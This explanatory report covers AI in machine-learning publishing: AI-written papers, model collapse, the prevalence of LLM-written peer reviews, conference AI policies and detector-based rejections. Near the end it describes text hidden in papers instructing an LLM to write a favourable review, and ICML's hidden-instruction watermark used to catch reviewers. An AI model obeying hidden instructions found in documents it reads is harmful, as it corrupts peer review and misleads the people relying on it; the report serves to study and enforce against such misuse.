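Many papers written with AI are sound. At the journal Organization Science, manuscripts with a little AI text did as well with the editors as those with none. Entirely AI-generated papers have also passed peer review, although the early examples were modest. With the organisers' permission, the team behind The AI Scientist submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Scientific American reports that the workshop accepted one, and the team withdrew all three after the review. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said a mediocre graduate student could do as well at a venue that accepts 70 percent of papers. At that rate, about two of three ordinary submissions would be accepted on average.

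Luo and colleagues mention a stronger case, a paper by the AI system Zochi at the main ACL conference in 2025, though people checked Zochi's work at several stages. By late 2026, AI had produced major results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including solutions to problems that had been open for decades. A conference that rejected papers just because AI wrote them could turn away such work.

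However, AI's success in mathematics does not make AI-generated experiments trustworthy. A specialist or a proof-checking program can verify a proof line by line, regardless of who or what wrote it, but readers can seldom check an experimental paper that way. Logs and code therefore matter more for experimental papers than for proofs, whether or not the authors used AI.

### Has slop damaged public trust?

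Hany Farid asked in the Financial Times why society should trust scientists who publish papers that are wrong. That is a reasonable warning, but there is little evidence that slop has already reduced public trust in scientists. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87 percent in April 2020 to 73 percent in October 2023, then rose to 76 percent a year later. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT was released.

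Those surveys were unlikely to detect an effect, because they ended before most of the AI-generated papers appeared and few people outside the field know what NeurIPS is. Trust among researchers may suffer sooner. An engineer who has wasted a week trying to reproduce a placeholder result will be slower to believe the next paper from an unknown author, even an honest one.

### Could slop ruin future models?

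The other harm in the article is model collapse, in which models get worse because they learn from text that earlier models produced. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in Nature in July 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on the first one's output, and repeated this for several generations. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

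Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that the usual experiment is unrealistic because it discards the earlier data. They repeated it with models of text, images and molecules. Performance got worse when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but not when they added it to the earlier data.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that each generation estimates an average from T numbers with variance σ², and the next generation's numbers scatter around that estimate. If every generation uses only the newest numbers, each one adds a full new error, and after n generations the expected squared error is

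nσ²/T

If the old numbers stay in the collection, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data in generation n. Its error moves the estimate by only 1/n as much, which adds 1/n² to the squared error instead of 1. The total is then

(σ²/T)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

and never exceeds about 1.64σ²/T. After ten generations, the squared error is ten times its original size with replacement, but only 1.55 times with accumulation.

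Later findings are less reassuring, though not as alarming as the original ones. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), showed mathematically that if even 1 percent of the training data is synthetic and of lower quality, adding more data of the same mixture can stop improving a model. They call this collapse too, although the model's output doesn't turn into nonsense. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues found that when the collection of data kept growing but each model trained on a fixed-size sample of it, performance declined slowly instead of breaking down.

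New scientific papers mostly add to old ones rather than replace them, and companies can choose which texts to train on, so slop is unlikely to make future models collapse into nonsense. It could still teach them particular falsehoods. A model that learns from the theorem-proving abstract may repeat its claim of a 100 percent success rate to a researcher who asks which method works best.

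## How many peer reviews are written by AI, and does it change decisions?

Reviewers seem to use LLMs considerably more than authors do. By late 2025, LLMs were writing about a fifth of the reviews at one leading conference. Reviews with AI text tend to give higher scores, mainly to weak papers. These higher scores probably change a small share of decisions, but nobody has measured the effect directly.

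### The scan of ICLR 2026

In November 2025, Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his ICLR submission. He asked for help on social media and offered a reward for an analysis of the whole conference. Pangram took up the offer (Plagiarism Today, *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, 2025).

Other authors had similar complaints. One received a review with 40 AI-generated questions. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a reviewer who objected to "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because the LLM could not read the figures. Another reviewer pasted in the model's answer along with its introductory remarks.

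Pangram used a newer tool that sorts texts into five levels, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. The 21 percent in the Financial Times article includes only the top level, which had 15,899 reviews. As a control, Emi ran the tool on ICLR's 2022 reviews. It classed none as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited, so errors on purely human text cannot explain the result. However, detectors often class a review as AI-generated when an LLM has expanded a person's own notes. The 21 percent is therefore the share of reviews worded by an LLM, and some of those reviewers had read the paper and formed an opinion.

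The table sets the 21 percent beside earlier and later figures.

| Reviews | Source | What counted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four conferences, 2023–24 | Liang and colleagues | Text that an LLM wrote or substantially altered | 6.5–16.9 |
| ICLR 2024 | Sharma and colleagues | Reviews with more than 15% AI text | 15.5 |
| ICLR 2025 | Sharma and colleagues | Reviews with more than 15% AI text | 26.7 |
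| ICLR 2026 | Emi | Fully AI-generated reviews | 21 |
| ICML 2026, papers under a ban on LLMs | Kim and colleagues | AI-generated or mixed reviews | 48 |
| ICML 2026, papers with some LLM use allowed | Kim and colleagues | AI-generated or mixed reviews | 63 |

The first row comes from the study in which Liang and colleagues introduced the mixture method. It covers ICLR 2024, NeurIPS 2023 and two smaller conferences, and is now mainly of historical interest. The rows count different things, so only the two from Sharma and colleagues can show a trend. The levels in those two rows are uncertain because Sharma and colleagues took their word frequencies from paper abstracts, which are written quite differently from reviews. But that problem affects both years, so it is unlikely to explain why the share rose by almost three quarters in one year.

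ICLR released the reviews for its 2027 conference in November 2026, but nobody seems to have published a comparable count of them yet.

### Why reviewers use LLMs

For ICLR 2026, reviewers had an average of five papers to review in two weeks. Bharath Hariharan, the senior program chair, called this load "much higher than what has been done in the past", according to *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*. The work is unpaid and, as Verma points out, falls mostly on graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors. Many of them review only because the conference requires authors to. A careful review doesn't carry the reviewer's name, and it takes hours that a student could spend on their own paper.

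The survey of ICML 2026 participants by Kim and colleagues supports this explanation. Reviewers who broke the conference's rules on LLMs often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. But many used LLMs for less drastic purposes than writing a review, most commonly to polish their own text (73.8 percent) and to understand the paper (66.5 percent).

The same pressures help explain why AI text is more common in reviews than in papers. At ICLR 2025, only 3.3 percent of papers passed the 15 percent threshold. A paper carries its authors' names and may help them get a job, so they have reason to care about every paragraph. Part of the gap probably comes from how AI text is measured. A reviewer who asks an LLM to write up some notes can pass the threshold with a few hundred words, while an author who asks an LLM to rewrite the introduction may stay below it, because the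 introduction is a small part of the paper.

### What AI-assisted reviews are like

Emi found that reviews were longer the more AI they contained, and attributes much of the difference to filler. Typical criticisms are requests for a larger test set, more examples, or an experiment very similar to one already in the paper, and authors still have to answer them.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, also found that AI-assisted reviews were longer. They used software to label the topic of each sentence in reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews devoted more of their length to summarising the paper and less to discussing its originality. At NeurIPS, the differences were small. The article is inconsistent about whether AI-assisted reviews discuss clarity and replicability more or less than other reviews.

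The comparison reviews also all date from before ChatGPT. If ICLR reviewers in general commented less on originality in 2025 than in 2022, AI-assisted reviews would show a decline even if the LLM didn't cause it. The drop in comments on originality is still plausible, since judging whether an idea is new takes knowledge of the field that a reviewer who relies on an LLM may lack.

LLMs may also direct attention to parts of a paper that people skip. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports this tendency in reviews its authors generated for papers from several conferences. ICML does not require reviewers to read appendices, so an author could face objections to material that the human reviewers did not read.

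AI-assisted reviewers report slightly less confidence in their assessments. In Sharma and colleagues' data, they averaged 3.61 on a five-point scale for papers without detected AI text, compared with 3.66 for other reviewers. When the researchers had GPT-4o write complete reviews, almost all of them listed a confidence of 4. People who use LLMs may therefore lower the number because they know how much help they had, but the 0.05 difference is small enough to have other causes.

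### Do LLM-assisted reviewers favor LLM-assisted papers?

In several experiments outside peer review, LLMs preferred text written by LLMs. If reviewers who use LLMs share this preference, authors could raise their scores by having an LLM rewrite their papers. Sharma and colleagues tested this on more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, with the same 15 percent threshold for both. The average scores at ICLR 2024 and 2025, on a 1-to-10 scale, at first suggest favoritism.

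| Paper | Other reviews | LLM-assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No LLM assistance detected | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-assisted papers scored lower than other papers whether or not the reviewer used an LLM, but they gained 0.38 points more than other papers from an LLM-assisted review. Adjusting for research area did not change this extra gain.

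LLM-assisted reviewers could still appear to favor LLM-assisted papers if they were only more lenient toward weak papers in general. In a hypothetical example, they add 0.5 points to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones, whether or not an LLM helped write them. If 70 percent of LLM-assisted papers and 40 percent of other papers are weak, LLM-assisted papers will gain 0.35 points on average and the others 0.20.

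To separate the two explanations, Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, so that differences in paper quality cancel out. They used 10,945 ICLR papers that had at least one LLM-assisted review and one other review. On average, the LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores than the other reviews, by 0.34 points for LLM-assisted papers and 0.24 points for the rest. The difference between those two gains is 0.10 points, down from 0.38, and could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

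They then set aside one human review of each paper and used its score as a rough measure of quality. When that score was 3 or lower, LLM-assisted reviewers rated the paper about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other reviewers did, but the gap disappeared for good papers. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2 percent of the lowest-scoring group and 2.2 percent of the highest. Within each quality group, the paired comparison showed no significant favoritism.

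Sharma and colleagues conclude that LLM-assisted reviewers are lenient towards weak papers in general, rather than towards AI text. The evidence for leniency is good, but the evidence that these reviewers don't favor AI text is weaker, because each quality group contained only 29 to 173 LLM-assisted papers, too few to detect a preference of a tenth of a point. A preference that small would probably not help an author much.

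The leniency may come from the reviewers as much as from the software. Someone who is rushed or unsure may both use an LLM and avoid harsh scores, and comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't account for such differences between reviewers. If more lenient people are more likely to use AI, AI reviews would have a higher average score than human ones even if reviewers used AI only to phrase their own opinions. The higher scores therefore may not support Emi's argument that reviewers must be handing over the judgement too.

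Complete reviews by GPT-4o were far more lenient, giving nearly every paper a 6 or a 7 regardless of quality. On ICLR 2025 papers, its scores were 1.6 points above the human scores for papers without detected AI text and 2.2 points above for LLM-assisted papers. Lower human scores for the LLM-assisted papers could again explain the larger gap without favoritism. A reviewer who gives every paper 6.5 adds 2.5 points to a paper that people rate 4 but only half a point to one they rate 6. Among accepted papers, GPT-4o was no more lenient towards LLM-assisted papers than towards the others.

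Models newer than GPT-4o also gave inflated scores. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 60 ICLR 2026 papers. The average score was 7.3 with GPT-5.1 and 6.1 with Claude, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. Real LLM-assisted reviewers in 2024 and 2025 were much less lenient than these agents, so most of them probably did not copy the model's score.

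Some AI reviews are also harsh, which averages don't show. One author withdrew a promising ICLR 2026 paper after it received two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram rated as entirely AI-generated. Some earlier informal analyses found that AI reviews were harsher than human ones.

### How much do these reviews affect decisions?

LLM-assisted reviews agree with the final decision slightly less often than other reviews. Sharma and colleagues counted a review as agreeing if it scored an accepted paper above 5 or a rejected paper at 5 or below. By that measure, 73.8 percent of LLM-assisted reviews agreed, compared with 77.7 percent of the others. Among borderline papers, most disagreements were high scores for papers that ICLR rejected.

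Baumann and colleagues found a larger gap at ICLR 2026, using 8,015 papers with at least one human and one fully AI-generated review. If one accepted and one rejected paper are picked at random, the accepted paper has the higher average human score 82 percent of the time and the higher average AI score 71 percent of the time. Part of this gap is probably because most of these papers must have had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of three scores is more reliable than a single score. Area chairs may also have recognised the AI reviews and discounted them.

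As a rough calculation, if one of a paper's four reviewers uses an LLM and gives it 0.25 points more as a result, the average score rises by about 0.06. According to Sharma and colleagues' model of ICLR decisions, that would raise a 50 percent chance of acceptance to about 55 percent. The true effect is probably smaller, because the extra points go mainly to weak papers, and few of those are close to acceptance.

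Area chairs use LLMs too. About 49 percent of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews had more than 15 percent AI text. Papers with such a meta-review were more likely to be accepted than others with similar scores in the same area, again by enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 55 percent. But the area chairs do not seem to have let an LLM make the decisions. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers, it accepted 19 percent of them, while the real area chairs had accepted 47 percent. The link between AI text and acceptance may exist because area chairs find it easier to have an LLM summarise praise than explain a rejection.

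A randomised experiment at ICML 2026 found that banning LLMs had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But many reviewers ignored the ban, so the experiment could have missed an effect as small as the one calculated here.

### Is an AI review harmful if its points are correct?

ICLR holds reviewers responsible for whatever they post, whether or not they used an LLM. Its chairs did not want to punish people for AI text if the judgements in a review were reasonable. They ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated, but asked them to treat this as only one sign of low quality. This is close to the view that only the validity of a review's points matters, so an error in a proof counts the same whether a person or an LLM found it.

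Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, disagrees. According to Emi, Imas argues that AI reviews are so much easier to produce that they would crowd out human judgement within a few rounds of reviewing. He also argues that checking whether an AI review is right takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. This second argument is too strong for simple errors. For example, one ICLR reviewer complained that a paper lacked information it contained, which an area chair could check in a minute. The argument is more convincing when a review says the paper's idea is not new, because only someone who knows the field can assess that.

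Some evidence suggests that AI reviews can make good points. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons at medical journals; the human reviewers did better in one and the AI in the other. But researchers who build and test a reviewing system take more care than a student who pastes in a PDF the night before the deadline, so these results are weak evidence about the quality of the 15,899 reviews at ICLR.

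More tests like these could settle whether AI reviews are accurate, but not whether authors are owed a judgement by a person who has read their work. Area chairs choose reviewers for their expertise, and a reviewer who passes the paper to an LLM doesn't apply that expertise. That reviewer also has no opinion of their own to reconsider when the authors reply. People who see peer review as a discussion among experts will mind this, though those who value it mainly for catching errors may not.

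A reviewer who uploads an unpublished manuscript to an AI service that keeps it or trains on it can expose the authors' ideas. The risk is smaller at ICLR, which posts submissions publicly. Reviewers can also run a model on their own computer without sending the paper to anyone.

The remaining objection is that AI reviews are too alike. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. Among the real ICLR 2026 reviews, fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, slightly higher than the 0.467 for the rest. The difference was larger in the test with AI agents, where reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88 when AI wrote them and 0.81 when people did. It grew further when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions.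 The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of more than a fifth of the papers.

At current levels, few papers get only AI reviews. If the fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 had been spread randomly across papers, with four reviews each, about 3 percent of papers would have received three or more. That is still some 600 papers whose authors would have gotten mostly feedback they could have generated themselves before submitting.

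## What do conferences forbid authors to do with AI?

Conferences give authors much more freedom with AI than they give reviewers. In 2026, authors could have an LLM draft a paper for ICML, ICLR or the NeurIPS main track, as long as they took responsibility for the paper and, at ICLR, disclosed the LLM's use. The exception was the NeurIPS Position Paper Track, which required people to write the text themselves. In June it rejected 178 of its 969 submissions under that rule, mostly on the evidence of an AI-text detector, and threatened to reject 123 more.

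### What the rules say

For its 2026 conference, ICLR told authors to disclose any use of an LLM, even for grammar, both in the paper and on the submission form. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose LLM use for 12 common research tasks and only advises them to disclose it for 16 others. ICML encourages authors to explain notable uses of AI in their research methods. In its main track, NeurIPS asks authors to describe LLM use only when the LLM is an important, original or non-standard part of the method. Of these five policies, only the NeurIPS call for position papers limits how much of the text an LLM may write.

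| Conference | AI drafting | What authors must disclose | What the rules forbid | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Allowed | Any use | Hiding LLM use; false or plagiarised content | Desk rejection |
| ICLR 2027 | Allowed | 12 listed tasks, in a mandatory section | Leaving out the section; false or plagiarised content | Possible desk rejection for false or plagiarised content |
| ICML 2026 | Allowed | Nothing (encouraged only) | Plagiarism and misconduct, including in AI text | Sanctions or rejection |
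| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Allowed | LLMs that are a notable part of the method | Incorrect or unoriginal content, including fabricated references | Rejection or loss of publication for breaches of the code of ethics |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Forbidden | Any use, with a statement that it complied | Any AI changes to the text beyond copy-editing and the like | Desk rejection of any of the author's papers in the track |

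Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) point out in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* that the conferences disagree on when authors must disclose AI use. All five sets of rules allow a researcher to write a paper in rough English and have ChatGPT correct it. She would have had to disclose this at ICLR in 2026 and in the position track, but not at ICML or in the NeurIPS main track. ICLR only recommends disclosure for 2027. If she instead gives ChatGPT an outline and checks every line of the draft it writes, only the position track's rules forbid it.

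ICLR's new disclosure rules are stricter about research than about writing. Authors must say whether AI helped them propose hypotheses, design experiments, prove claims, generate synthetic data or interpret results, but disclosing that it helped "draft parts of a research paper" is only recommended. This priority is sensible because a detector can estimate whether an LLM wrote the introduction, but reviewers need the authors to tell them that it also interpreted the results. Some of the boundaries are harder to defend. Disclosure is required for implementing methods but only recommended for writing software code, so code that an AI agent wrote for an experiment could fall under either rule. Authors must also disclose using an LLM to translate a Korean draft, but they need not disclose using one to polish weak English.

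All three conferences' 2026 rules require human authors and forbid text hidden from human readers that instructs an LLM to write a favorable review. ICLR treats such text as attempted collusion. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, hidden instructions in one paper can get all of an author's submissions rejected, even if a co-author added them without that author's knowledge. The same document's requirement that a paper be "entirely written by the authors" is almost certainly a rule against plagiarism, not a ban on LLMs, because it appears in a paragraph on citing other people's work and the call for papers expressly allows AI help with writing.

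Some rules address mass production of papers whether or not AI was involved. ICML tightened its policy on what it calls thinly sliced contributions, which are large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. It says generative AI has made this problem worse. Authors must cite and discuss their own related submissions to the same conference, and ICML can reject all their papers if they do not. Organisers can enforce this rule by comparing the papers, without an AI detector.

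Only the position track, therefore, can be said to ban AI, and even there authors may use it in the research that leads to the paper. The track received 969 submissions, compared with 24,661 at ICML and 19,525 at ICLR. When ICML banned LLM-generated text in 2023, its chairs were worried about plagiarism and about who owned the text. The Decoder reported that they saw three possible owners: the user, the model's developer and the people whose work the model was trained on. Three years later, ICML left these problems to authors, who must take full responsibility for whatever an LLM writes for them.

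A disclosure rule is hard to enforce against authors who say nothing. After the complaints about AI-generated papers in autumn 2025, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed LLM use. It used detectors to decide which papers area chairs should examine, but promised to act only if a chair found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. An author who hid extensive LLM use and made no visible mistakes was probably safe at ICLR, whereas the position track could reject a paper without such mistakes.

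### How the position track enforced its rule

NeurIPS (2026) did not mention the AI rule when it announced changes to the track in March, but it urged authors to read the rewritten call for papers, which stated the rule in full. Authors had to declare their AI use and confirm that they had complied with the rule.

After the May deadline, the track's chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, and 273 of 969 (28.2 percent) scored 100 percent. (The chairs count 971 submissions in their comparison with other tracks.) They used the shorter windows of about 100 words for their decisions, which cut the share of papers scoring at least 90 percent from 42.7 to 12.7 percent.

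NeurIPS's chairs also tested whether Pangram could tell permitted from forbidden uses, by having GPT-5.5 process their ten pre-ChatGPT passages in various ways. Proofreading and light copy-editing were clearly permitted. The chairs considered four other uses borderline but permissible: heavy line editing, reorganising an argument, alternating human and AI revisions, and translation. The forbidden uses included having the LLM write a passage from a one-sentence plan or change the author's reasoning, and making minor edits to a passage the LLM had written. The chairs report that Pangram flagged the forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones. When a person began a passage and the LLM completed it, Pangram never flagged it if the LLM had written 20 percent or less.

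The chairs then combined the scores with other information about the authors.

| Pangram score | Other condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected without ordinary appeal | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had several single-author submissions, or another desk-rejected paper | Rejected without ordinary appeal | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | Rejected without ordinary appeal | 22 |
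| 80% to below 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors could show that they had complied | 123 |

The extra conditions mattered more than is obvious from the table. If 12.7 percent of papers scored at least 90 percent, that is about 123 papers (the match with the last row is a coincidence), but only 77 are in the first row. Assuming the chairs counted each paper once and none had been withdrawn, the other 46 are in the second and third rows. The remaining papers in those rows, about 55, scored below 90 percent. Their authors lost the right to an ordinary appeal because of what they had declared or what else they or their co-authors had submitted.

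The chairs took no action against many other papers with a lot of AI text. Even with the shorter windows, about 600 submissions scored at least 50 percent, and the chairs acted against 301 of them. The other 300 or so presumably came with a declaration of some AI use, since the chairs rejected papers in this range that lacked one. This rewarded honesty, which matters because authors will declare less if they suspect that it invites scrutiny, as Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia warn. It is also a little odd, because the rule forbade AI drafting even when authors declared it.

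### Why the chairs put the burden of proof on authors

The chairs argue that if authors submit AI text unchecked, reviewers have to verify it. The track was already short of reviewers. About 35 percent of them had been unresponsive in 2025, which delayed decisions and made some authors miss the deadlines of other conferences. The chairs add that even when AI text is sound, it is unclear who deserves credit for it.

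This premise is well supported, since reviewers and organisers elsewhere have made the same complaint. But it concerns unchecked text, while the rule also covers text that an author has checked line by line. The chairs justify the wider rule by arguing that outsiders cannot tell the two apart. An author might verify every sentence and use the LLM only to rephrase their own ideas, but reviewers would have to take the author's word for it. The chairs no longer thought such declarations were enough, because so many submissions appeared to break the rule.

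Readers can seldom tell from the text alone how carefully someone checked it. A conversation can reveal more, as an editor at the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research found by questioning authors about their papers, according to 机器之心. But the chairs would need a lot of time to question authors about several hundred papers, and they think the research community should not have to do that work to draw such fine distinctions. Since authors choose how much AI to use, the chairs think those who use a lot should keep records and produce them on request. They also believe that AI drafting brings readers little benefit in a position paper, which is mostly argument, so nothing offsets the burden of checking.

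If all this is right, a venue that announced its rule in advance can reasonably require authors whose papers show strong signs of AI drafting to prove that they used AI properly. This justifies the chairs' treatment of the 123 papers much better than their treatment of the 178, whose authors had no ordinary opportunity to prove anything. An author with perfect records and a score of 92 percent was worse off than one with no records and a score of 75 percent who had declared some AI use.

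The request for proof had problems too. Authors had to provide an online version of the paper with its editing history and identify the version before the AI edits, the version after the most substantial of them, and the final version. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its work. The call for papers had contained nothing about keeping such a history. Someone who wrote in an ordinary text editor and saved over the old file could have followed the rule and still had no history to provide. An author who had used no AI would not have a "pre-AI" version to identify, although the chairs were willing to consider other evidence.

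### Were the thresholds reliable?

A score of 80 percent is good evidence against an author only if papers that follow the rule rarely score that high. The chairs call their thresholds conservative, but they give no error rate and chose the thresholds after seeing the scores. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that before a venue looks at any cases, it should decide how many false accusations it will tolerate, because that is the only time it can choose the number honestly. Chicago Booth describes a similar proposal, in which an institution caps the share of human texts that may be wrongly flagged, at 0.5 percent for example, and compares detectors under that cap. In the audit behind that proposal, Pangram was the only detector that performed well enough with all four AI models tested. A cap of 0.5 percent would have allowed about five false accusations among the track's 969 papers.

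The chairs' control group partly answers this objection. None of 159 papers published at FAccT in 2022 scored 50 percent or more with the default windows. With no errors in a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be up to about 1.9 percent, which would be at most 18 papers in the track. The chairs used a higher threshold, 80 or 90 percent, for all but 22 of the 301 papers they acted against. The thresholds were also high enough that some AI-written papers would have avoided outright rejection on the score alone. Of the ten position papers that the chairs had ChatGPT write, three scored between 70 and 90 percent with the shorter windows, which was too low for such a rejection.

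As with the ICLR reviews, false accusations make up a smaller share of the flags when more authors break the rule. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia consider a hypothetical detector that catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant papers. If 30 percent of the position track's papers broke the rule, this detector would have flagged about 233 of them, along with 7 compliant papers. The 30 percent is a guess based on Pangram's scores, so the argument is partly circular, but the clean result on the FAccT papers makes it unlikely that the high scores are mostly errors.

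The chairs' only evidence of how often Pangram flags papers that a person wrote and an LLM then edited as the rule allows is the test on ten passages, since the control group does not establish this rate. Pangram made no errors on the ten passages, but its true error rate for a given use could still be as high as 26 percent. Even at that rate, chance errors would seldom lead to a rejection. For a 6,000-word paper to score 80 percent, Pangram would have to flag 48 of its roughly 60 short windows, and it would flag about 16 on average. The danger is again that the errors cluster in particular authors' papers.

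### Is the rule unfair to people who write in a second language?

That danger is greatest with translation. If an author writes a whole paper in Mandarin and has an LLM translate it, every window contains LLM-translated text, so the score could be close to 100 percent if Pangram mistakes translation for AI drafting. The chairs consider translation borderline but permissible, and they report that Pangram flagged no translations in their test. But they started with published English passages, so the test may not represent papers originally written in another language.

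Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia say that detector errors disproportionately affect non-native English speakers. They cite a 2023 study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, which is too old to have tested the version of Pangram that the chairs used. Saha and colleagues' more recent test on peer reviews is more reassuring about polishing, since Pangram flagged at most 5.5 percent of polished human reviews, whichever LLM did the polishing. The chairs did not publish the rejections by country or first language, so outsiders can't check whether they were uneven. The chairs could test the risk directly by having an LLM translate complete papers written in other languages before ChatGPT, then running Pangram on the translations.

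The appeal procedure should suit the author with the Mandarin draft, because that draft is about the best possible proof that she developed the argument before using AI. But she could appeal only if her score was between 80 and 90 percent and none of the other conditions applied to her. With a score of 95 percent, she would have had no ordinary way to submit the draft.

### Should quality be the only test?

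Some researchers think a conference should judge papers on their quality and ignore how they were written. In their view, a good argument is worth reading even if an AI phrased it, and reviewers will reject the bad ones anyway. The chairs present no evidence that the rejected papers were worse than the others. Papers with a lot of AI text have done worse on average at other venues, but an average is a poor reason to reject a particular paper.

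However, reviewers can only judge a paper's quality by reading it, and the rule is meant to spare them that work. At four reviews per paper, the 178 rejections would have saved about 700 reviews. Whether that was worth it depends on how many good papers the track lost. NeurIPS could estimate this from its own records by comparing the review scores of the 300 or so papers that went forward with AI scores of at least 50 percent to those of papers with lower AI scores. If both groups were reviewed equally well, the only remaining reasons to reject papers for their AI scores would be the questions of credit and verification.

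The quality argument is also weaker for position papers than for most others. A researcher's position on a problem they have thought about for years matters partly because it is theirs, and readers may want to debate it with them at the conference. A proof or a data set is useful even if its authors cannot discuss it well. This may be why NeurIPS has the strict rule in this track and not in the main one, although the chairs justify it more by the burden on reviewers.

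### What happened to the appeals?

The 123 authors or groups of authors had until 15 June 2026, less than two weeks after the chairs announced the decisions, to send their evidence or withdraw. NeurIPS does not seem to have published how many did either, or how many appeals succeeded. In its June newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) repeated the original figures without giving an outcome. Final decisions on papers were due on 24 September. The contents list of NeurIPS's 8 November newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026) does not mention the appeals.

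The results would be the best available check on the detector, because they would show how many authors whose papers scored between 80 and 90 percent could document their own work. They would still undercount wrongly accused authors, since some who followed the rule probably had no editing history to send. The track rejected between 18.4 and 31.1 percent of its submissions over AI use, depending on how the appeals went, not counting any that authors withdrew.

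## Do rules against AI in reviewing work?

Bans reduce the use of AI in reviewing but do not come close to ending it. At ICML 2026, more than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs admitted using them. The conference used text hidden in the papers to catch about 500 reviewers breaking the ban, and rejected 497 submissions as a penalty. A randomised experiment at the same conference found that the ban had almost no effect on scores or on which papers were accepted.

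### Two policies at one conference

Rules for reviewers vary widely. Kim and colleagues found that some conferences, including the computer vision meetings CVPR and ECCV, ban reviewers from using LLMs at all. The journals Nature and PNAS allow help with language only, while ICLR relies mainly on disclosure. ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025, and for 2026 it offered two policies.

Policy A prohibited LLMs at every stage, apart from accidental use through tools like search engines and spell checkers. Under Policy B, reviewers could ask an LLM to explain concepts, find related work and polish the finished review. They could also upload the paper to a service that did not train on it and limited how long it kept the data. But they could not ask the LLM to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review. ICML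 described a model workflow in which the reviewer reads the paper with an LLM's help, writes the assessment without it, and then uses the LLM again only for the wording.

*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers expected any single rule to alienate a large part of the community. Of the 74 past reviewers who answered a survey, about 40 percent strongly preferred a ban as reviewers, and about 30 percent strongly preferred the permissive policy. As authors, they split evenly. About 40 percent of respondents said that a ban on LLM help with writing would hamper them and might make them stop reviewing.

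The ban was less popular when ICML asked everyone. Authors required the ban for 29.4 percent of the 23,918 main-track papers. Of 16,824 reviewers, 16.2 percent preferred the ban, 33.9 percent preferred the permissive policy and 49.9 percent accepted either. The earlier survey was small, and people with strong views were probably more likely to answer it.

Each reviewer followed one policy for all their papers, so a single paper that required the ban was enough to put a reviewer under it. This helps explain why 63 percent of reviewers were under the ban although few had asked for it. ICML did not impose it on anyone who preferred Policy B, but authors could require the ban for their own paper only if they also accepted it as reviewers.

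### How ICML caught reviewers

ICML enforced the ban with a hidden-instruction watermark, which is text hidden from human readers of a PDF, with instructions telling an LLM to include chosen phrases in its review. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, and software searched the reviews for both. A person checked every match, for example to rule out cases where the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

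The number of possible pairs is

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

so the chance that ICML picked any particular pair for a paper was less than one in ten billion. The chance of wrongly flagging a review is somewhat higher, because a review may contain several phrases from the dictionary. A review with k of them contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If k is 8, there are 28 pairs, and the chance that one of them is the chosen pair is about 1 in 500 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, the chance of even one false match would then be about 1 in 10,000. Shah and colleagues give the same figure for the real watermark.

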